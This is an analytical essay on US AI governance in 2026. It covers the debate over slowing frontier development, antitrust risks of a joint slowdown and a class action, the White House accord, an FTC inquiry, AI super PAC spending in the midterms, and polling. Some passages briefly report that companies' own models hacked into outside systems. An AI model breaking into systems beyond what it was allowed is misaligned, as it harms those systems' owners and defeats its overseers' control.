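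Kahn answered Sacks by comparing AI to other industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict rules on food and labor. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet the rules leave the public better off. Most people also support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. As for rivalry with other countries, the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

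These examples show that regulation need not end competition, but they are weaker evidence about approval before release, which Sacks was attacking. A restaurant needs a permit to open but not for each new dish. American carmakers certify their own models, and the government orders recalls if something is wrong. Drug approval, the comparison Kevin Hassett had made in May, is closer to what Sacks feared. The nuclear example is also limited, because the government that wrote those rules was building the weapons itself and could decide how much delay to accept.

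Kahn pointed out that Beijing has stricter rules than Washington on data labeling and identifying AI-generated content. Such rules hardly delay the training of stronger models, so this doesn't answer Sacks. Amodei's answer is better. He would keep advanced chips from China while the democracies slowed down together, which he thought would preserve the American lead. That can work only if the delay is shorter than the lead, or if China slows down too. In November, Amodei welcomed a White House hotline for reporting AI incidents to and from China, but a hotline does much less than an agreement on pace would.

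### Who would gain from a shared limit

After the September call, suspicion of self-interest spread well beyond Sacks. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". In December, the site's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) was still asking who would benefit most from Amodei's rules.

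Writers on the left shared the suspicion but wanted more government. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

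Whether a shared limit favors the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. If everyone agrees to improve by no more than 5 points a month, the scores after four months are 120 and 100, so the leader is still 20 points ahead. If everyone instead agrees to stop at 110 for the time being, the leader gets there in one month and the rival catches up two months later.

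Amodei's September essay refers to limits on the *rate* of progress, the kind that would preserve Anthropic's lead. This gives his critics a better argument than most of them made. But the danger he describes comes from speed, so his support for such limits doesn't prove a selfish motive. And if the limits applied only to the strongest developers, start-ups and open models could keep improving at full speed and would close the gap, the opposite of what Palihapitiya predicted.

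ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that other critics thought the executives were courting investors and voters ahead of share sales and the midterm elections. OpenAI's later conduct fits this explanation poorly, because Altman said on September 29 that the company would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

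Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between competitors, called horizontal agreements, receive the closest attention. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, as illegal without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

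Courts do not automatically count safety among those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement among AI developers to improve their products more slowly because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar argument.

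The law is this strict for practical reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. Companies that agree to hold back a technology can always give a respectable reason, and judges cannot easily tell whether it is the real one.

The risk varies a good deal with what the companies do together:

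| Conduct | Likely risk under section 1 |
| --- | --- |
| One company pauses on its own, as OpenAI did | None, because there is no agreement |
| Several companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Very low, because courts protect joint lobbying |
| They warn one another about break-ins and jailbreaks | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They adopt common safety tests | Moderate, and higher if the tests shut out rivals |
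| They agree to hold back stronger models until a set date | High, because customers get worse products for longer |

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. Altman could safely proceed with evaluators and shared warnings and leave a joint limit on the pace of AI development for later, so he was not quite claiming that the law allows everything Amodei had in mind. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

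*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks without one. An exemption could do damage if Congress wrote it broadly, because companies that meet to discuss release dates can easily go on to discuss prices. But critics who say no exemption is necessary need to specify which talks they mean, because they are probably right about shared tests and probably wrong about a binding limit on progress.

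### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They are seeking an injunction and triple damages, which are standard in private antitrust cases.

The plaintiffs, whose complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, argue that the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake, as Stan notes, and they may not need to after the *Engineers* decision.

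The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one. Executives often agree in public about where their industry should go, and a judge may read the posts as opinions or as part of a legally protected campaign for legislation. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes cooperation, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without promising to delay anything.

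The subscribers must also show that customers lost something. OpenAI delayed one model that autumn, but it acted alone and the delay was short, so they will have trouble identifying a period when the alleged conspiracy slowed the four companies down.

The case was two days old when Stan described it, so the companies had not yet challenged it in court. They can first ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge must then assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide whether they would amount to an illegal agreement. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and the companies' private discussions about pace would matter more than anything they posted. That prospect alone might make lawyers cautious about joint safety meetings.

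### What the antitrust experts advised

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether competitors need special protection if they agree to slow down for safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the government. The published answers are anonymous and come from a group the Chamber chose, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of what antitrust experts as a whole think.

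Several experts preferred an existing tool. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can issue a similar advisory opinion. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". These letters do not stop customers from suing, a gap that *Buist* makes obvious.

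The experts disagreed about what ordinary antitrust analysis can do. One thought the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation". Another cited the *Engineers* case and objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the skill to weigh competition against safety. The expert warned that if agencies did so for AI, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since an agency can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption for explicit coordination.

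One expert rejected the question, arguing that the government should regulate AI directly because American antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions and the major developers have shown that their incentives do not protect society. Direct regulation would also remove most of the legal problem, since developers would not need to agree with one another if a statute required every developer to wait for a test.

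In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practicing antitrust lawyer, likewise finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. One existing option is a federal law that reduces the damages companies face over joint research and standard setting if they notify the government. But the law generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it would offer little protection for a pact to slow down.

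### The order and accord of September 29

Trump held a lunch for technology executives at the White House on September 29 and produced two documents. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Dickey notes in a lawyer's analysis, *AI by any other name?*, that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. The order did not change safety rules by itself, but the new term could affect them if Congress adopted a definition that covered different systems.

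The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI event that day.

The companies agreed to four layers of control:

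1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

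They also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open whether these measures should one day become law.

The arrangement resembles how public companies guard against accounting fraud, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. This is a sensible model, particularly the board committee. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee that hears directly from the auditors might have learned of such warnings without relying on those executives.

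In accounting, though, the law requires the audits, auditors apply detailed rules, and a federal board inspects the auditors. The accord is 308 words long, and its reported terms include no standard for a safe model, no deadline, no penalty and no level of danger at which a company must stop. A company could pick a friendly auditor, pass the audit and publish nothing. ABC News noted that the administration had not yet explained how the companies should carry out the promises.

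The accord also leaves out the main point of Amodei's call, his proposed limits on the rate of progress. Its outside evaluator resembles his first step, although an auditor who visits once a year sees much less than one who works in the building. The accord also includes no power to block a release. Anthropic had requested such a power two weeks earlier, and the Senate's draft bill that month would have given it to the government.

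Officials presented these omissions as a virtue. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Vice President Vance welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, called it "no substitute for hard law".

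The case for self-policing is that the accord took effect at once and included companies that had resisted other arrangements. Meta had refused to sign any part of the European code of practice, but Zuckerberg signed the accord. It also goes further than the 2023 White House pledges on who inside a company must check the work. But it is voluntary, as those pledges were, and Trump repealed the order Biden had built on them. Three years after the pledges, and after a series of break-ins by the companies' own models, the federal government was again asking companies for promises.

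Trump's involvement does not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* that officials' encouragement does not legalize a joint scheme that Congress has not authorized. Regular meetings about safety standards are probably lawful, but a decision at one to delay the next generation of models would carry much the same risk as before.

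By November, Amodei was treating the accord as a basis for legislation. He noted that it recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, then asked for a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits. The law would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

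While the White House praised self-policing, the FTC was investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, which also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

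The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the case for using that power here is straightforward. Companies sell AI models partly by describing their safeguards. If those descriptions are false, customers have paid for protection they did not get. The commission has used the same power to enforce companies' privacy promises since the 1990s. The incidents were real, and OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic, received a subpoena too.

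The main reason to see the inquiry as pressure is its context. The administration had already tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge had found that it did so to punish criticism. Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, which weakened its independence from the White House. An investigation can also hurt a company without reaching court. Anthropic said this one could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

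None of this shows that the commission chose its targets for political reasons. The content of its demands would be better evidence of its motives. A consumer protection case could reasonably ask whether a safeguard worked as advertised, but it would have little reason to ask about executives' political statements or their support for regulation. If the commission brings a case, it will have to identify the claims it considers deceptive, and a court can check them.

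The inquiry also gives the accord a possible legal effect that Trump did not mention. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then skips them may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the audits. The commission could therefore enforce some of the "morally binding" promises. Enforcement would make the promises more credible, but it would also give companies a reason to keep future promises vague.

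## Money, votes and public opinion in the 2026 election

When Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026, they were on opposite sides of an election campaign. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a network that opposes strict AI rules, while Amodei had given $1 million to a rival network that wants more such rules. Both networks work mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

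Voters were less divided than the donors. Majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, and Republican and Democratic voters disagreed mainly when pollsters asked what the government should do to a particular company.

### The two networks

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the writer Molly White's summary of official filings, puts the total raised by the group's super PACs at $80.8 million, so these three households supplied more than 90% of it. The group claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but NOTUS,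 a Washington news site, noted that this figure includes affiliated nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors.

Public First started a few months later to counter it. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run its two party arms. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

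Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to the nonprofit. It explained that it had supported state transparency laws but that, with models improving so fast, "transparency alone is insufficient". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the group from spending the gift on elections. That restriction has limited effect, because a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Amodei and five Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

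Neither side was open about all its money. Public First Action wants AI developers to disclose more, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group had passed super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic, and the group would not name those donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleged this broke federal disclosure rules.

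AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future accounted for $37.6 million of this in White's tracker and Public First for $23.3 million by late October. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores. Public First spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, but $13.2 million of the Democratic money supported Bores. In all other races combined, it spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats.

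### The Bores primary

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, an open House seat in Manhattan that Democrats were almost certain to hold in November.

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores. By February it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Some of the most prominent attack ads were about immigration and criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left because of Palantir's work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.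 The choice to attack Bores on immigration suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against a candidate over his support for AI regulation.

Bores complained that the spending would deter other legislators from writing AI laws, Newsday reported. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $8.2 million against him. Estimates of spending in his favor vary with the groups included. The filings in White's tracker show $13.2 million from Public First's network, Sataua reported about $15 million, and AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives $19.3 million for all the pro-Bores groups with ties to Anthropic. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

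On June 23 Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35.0 percent to 39.1.

We can't tell from this race whether the industry's money beat Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, because nobody can observe the same primary without the ads. His allies in the AI fight outspent his opponents by at least $5 million. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes the support of the retiring congressman, for whom Lasher had once worked, and The Verge pointed to Lasher's ties to the city's political establishment and to a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The two men were tied in a May poll, and Lasher won by four points, so any of these factors could have decided the result.

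The result is also weak evidence of whether Democrats want regulation, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. This matters more than the margin, because voters who disliked the RAISE Act had no obvious candidate among the leading two.

The primary is better evidence about the donors' strategy. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 and tried to make examples of its critics. This strategy can work even if the ads change few votes, because legislators elsewhere see only that someone regulated the industry, attracted millions of dollars in attacks, and lost. But they could also notice that Bores attracted even more money in support. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary,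 and its organizers attributed this to a backlash against the other side's spending. Bores later said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads a left-leaning technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. Most of the other primaries were even weaker evidence of whether the strategies worked. Leading the Future backed candidates in three Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina in March, and all three won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the districts as safe for the party. The winners may still be grateful for the support, but a super PAC that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not it persuades anyone.

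### The November results

AI groups spent far less in the general election. Sledge found only 5 percent of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular the industry was. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

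Its largest spending in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where its affiliates supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
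| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
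| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

These figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here, and Public First's side won two of its four. Party explains the results better than AI money does, because the Democrat won six of the seven races in a year when Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. In Florida, the industry network's candidate beat the safety network's, probably because the industry's candidate was the Democrat.

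Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote that safety PACs "won big". That is true of Tomorrow Together, a smaller group that won all six of its races, but it overstates Public First's success. There is stronger evidence that money failed than that safety won. Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

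Voters opposed AI most directly in local votes on data centers, buildings full of computers that run AI models. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger about data centers also helped Democrats in important races. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cited a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people cited other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

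Opposition to a data center is weak evidence of support for safety commitments. Someone may vote against one because of noise or higher electricity bills and have no opinion about whether a developer should test if its models can help people make biological weapons. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their main concern and 21 percent named job losses.

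### What the polls found

The best recent poll on the speed of AI comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, after the executives' call to slow down and just before the White House accord. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, but Democrats were much more likely to say so (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent).

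According to the Associated Press report *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Both parties agreed on these aims. Only about half gave the same importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about China and economic growth, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

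Concern about the speed of AI was high before the events of the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63 percent in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC found in September. The gap between the parties may have widened, however. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* from May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points.

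Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, so Republicans may have followed him. But the two organizations recruit respondents differently and offer slightly different answer choices, which could explain part of the difference. AP-NORC would have to repeat its own question to show whether opinion changed.

Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI well. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Trump's approval on AI was 31 percent, so many people who thought AI was going too fast were unhappy with his record but didn't expect much better from Democrats.

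#### The dispute with the Pentagon

On February 25, 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults about military AI. The technology think tank ITIF paid for the survey and published it as ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The questions run from broad principles to the government's treatment of Anthropic:

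| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit uses of their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 15 |
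| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute only) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |

Most Republicans agreed with a principle behind Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, and most thought companies had a responsibility to set limits. Far fewer objected when the government acted against a company that had set them. Loyalty to the administration probably explains some of this gap. Some Republicans may also want humans to control weapons but agree with the Pentagon that a supplier should not make that rule.

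More than half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were forming an opinion as they answered. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* surveyed 1,541 registered voters and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a poll showing wide support for limits on surveillance and weapons, but its president, Brad Carson, helps lead Public First. The ITIF survey deserves more weight than the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, partly because it includes results that are uncomfortable for Anthropic's supporters.

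### Does the description change opinion?

Trump justified his opposition to slowing down by pointing to China. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" may have raised that share, but the poll gives no sign that mentioning China is enough to win over most voters. Conservatives, men and people over 65 were more likely than others to prefer speed.

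To measure how much a poll question's wording matters, researchers have to divide respondents at random, describe the same policy differently to each group, and compare the answers. Pollsters have seldom tested the competing descriptions of AI safety this way. The Politico poll on data centers changed the policy itself by adding a cost to respondents. Support for building a data center nearby fell from 37 percent to 23 percent if it would raise the respondent's energy bill by $5 a month, and to 12 percent if the increase was $50. The drop shows that people care about the price, not that they respond to a description.

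Experiments on other subjects show that a party leader's position can shift supporters' own views considerably. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about policies such as the minimum wage. They told some randomly chosen respondents that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Trump had taken both sides of these issues at different times, so neither statement was false. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they were told was his, even when it was the liberal one.

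The same design would help explain the gap in the AI polls. Suppose a pollster interviewed 900 Republicans and told half of them that Trump opposes slowing AI down. The margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be 6 to 7 points. The share of Republicans who said "too quickly" was 12 points lower in September than in YouGov's spring poll, so if Trump's position caused most of that difference, the experiment should detect it. If the experiment found no effect that large, the pollsters' methods or the events of the summer would be better explanations.

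### Divisions within the parties

Republican politicians and commentators disagree about AI more than the White House's position suggests. The split is between investors such as Sacks and Andreessen and populists who distrust large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat in 2025 on a bill that would require the government to evaluate advanced AI before its release. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, campaigned against federal preemption of state laws.

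The split also appeared in conservative commentary on the Pentagon dispute. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* identified Amodei as a donor to Kamala Harris and took the Pentagon's side. The New American, a magazine further to the right, took nearly the opposite view in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, which treated the government's ambitions as the danger. In the ITIF survey, 44 percent of Republican voters who knew about the dispute called the penalties necessary and 39 percent called them overreach.

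These divisions allowed both super PAC networks to support Republicans. According to Fox News, Leading the Future supported some candidates whom Trump had also endorsed, including Flint in Montana. Public First supported conservatives such as Ricketts, which makes it hard to describe the safety side as a project of the left. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, still tried to do so in Kansas, where the Republican it supported lost the seat. Its ad praised AI but warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

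Democrats disagree about how far to trust the industry. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million each on Ritchie Torres in New York and two House candidates in Illinois, so it evidently thought some of the party's politicians would welcome AI investment and a single national standard. But other House Democrats quickly rejected Lori Trahan's preemption draft in June. Sanders wants to pause construction of new data centers, which goes much further than the testing and disclosure that Anthropic supports. Some critics on this wing also distrust Anthropic and suspect that Public First is promoting rules that would help its chief funder's business, which is close to Sacks's charge.

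### What the new majorities have promised

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The Associated Press reported that they had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, gives a later count, with Democrats ahead 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate and the remaining seats undecided. The firm dates that count to November 1, two days before the election, which must be a mistake.

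Democratic leaders have repeatedly called AI a priority, and some winners mentioned it in their victory speeches, but the party has not committed to a particular bill. Hashim predicts a law early in 2027 with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than Trahan's draft. WilmerHale expects hearings first, including questions about the twice-renamed testing center and about how the Department of War's relationships with AI developers have affected its purchasing. The firm also advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their promises match what they tell Congress.

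Passing a law would require Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if every member voted. Hawley and the other populists might supply the first five Senate votes, but getting 12 would be much harder unless Republican politicians came to share their voters' view that AI is moving too fast.
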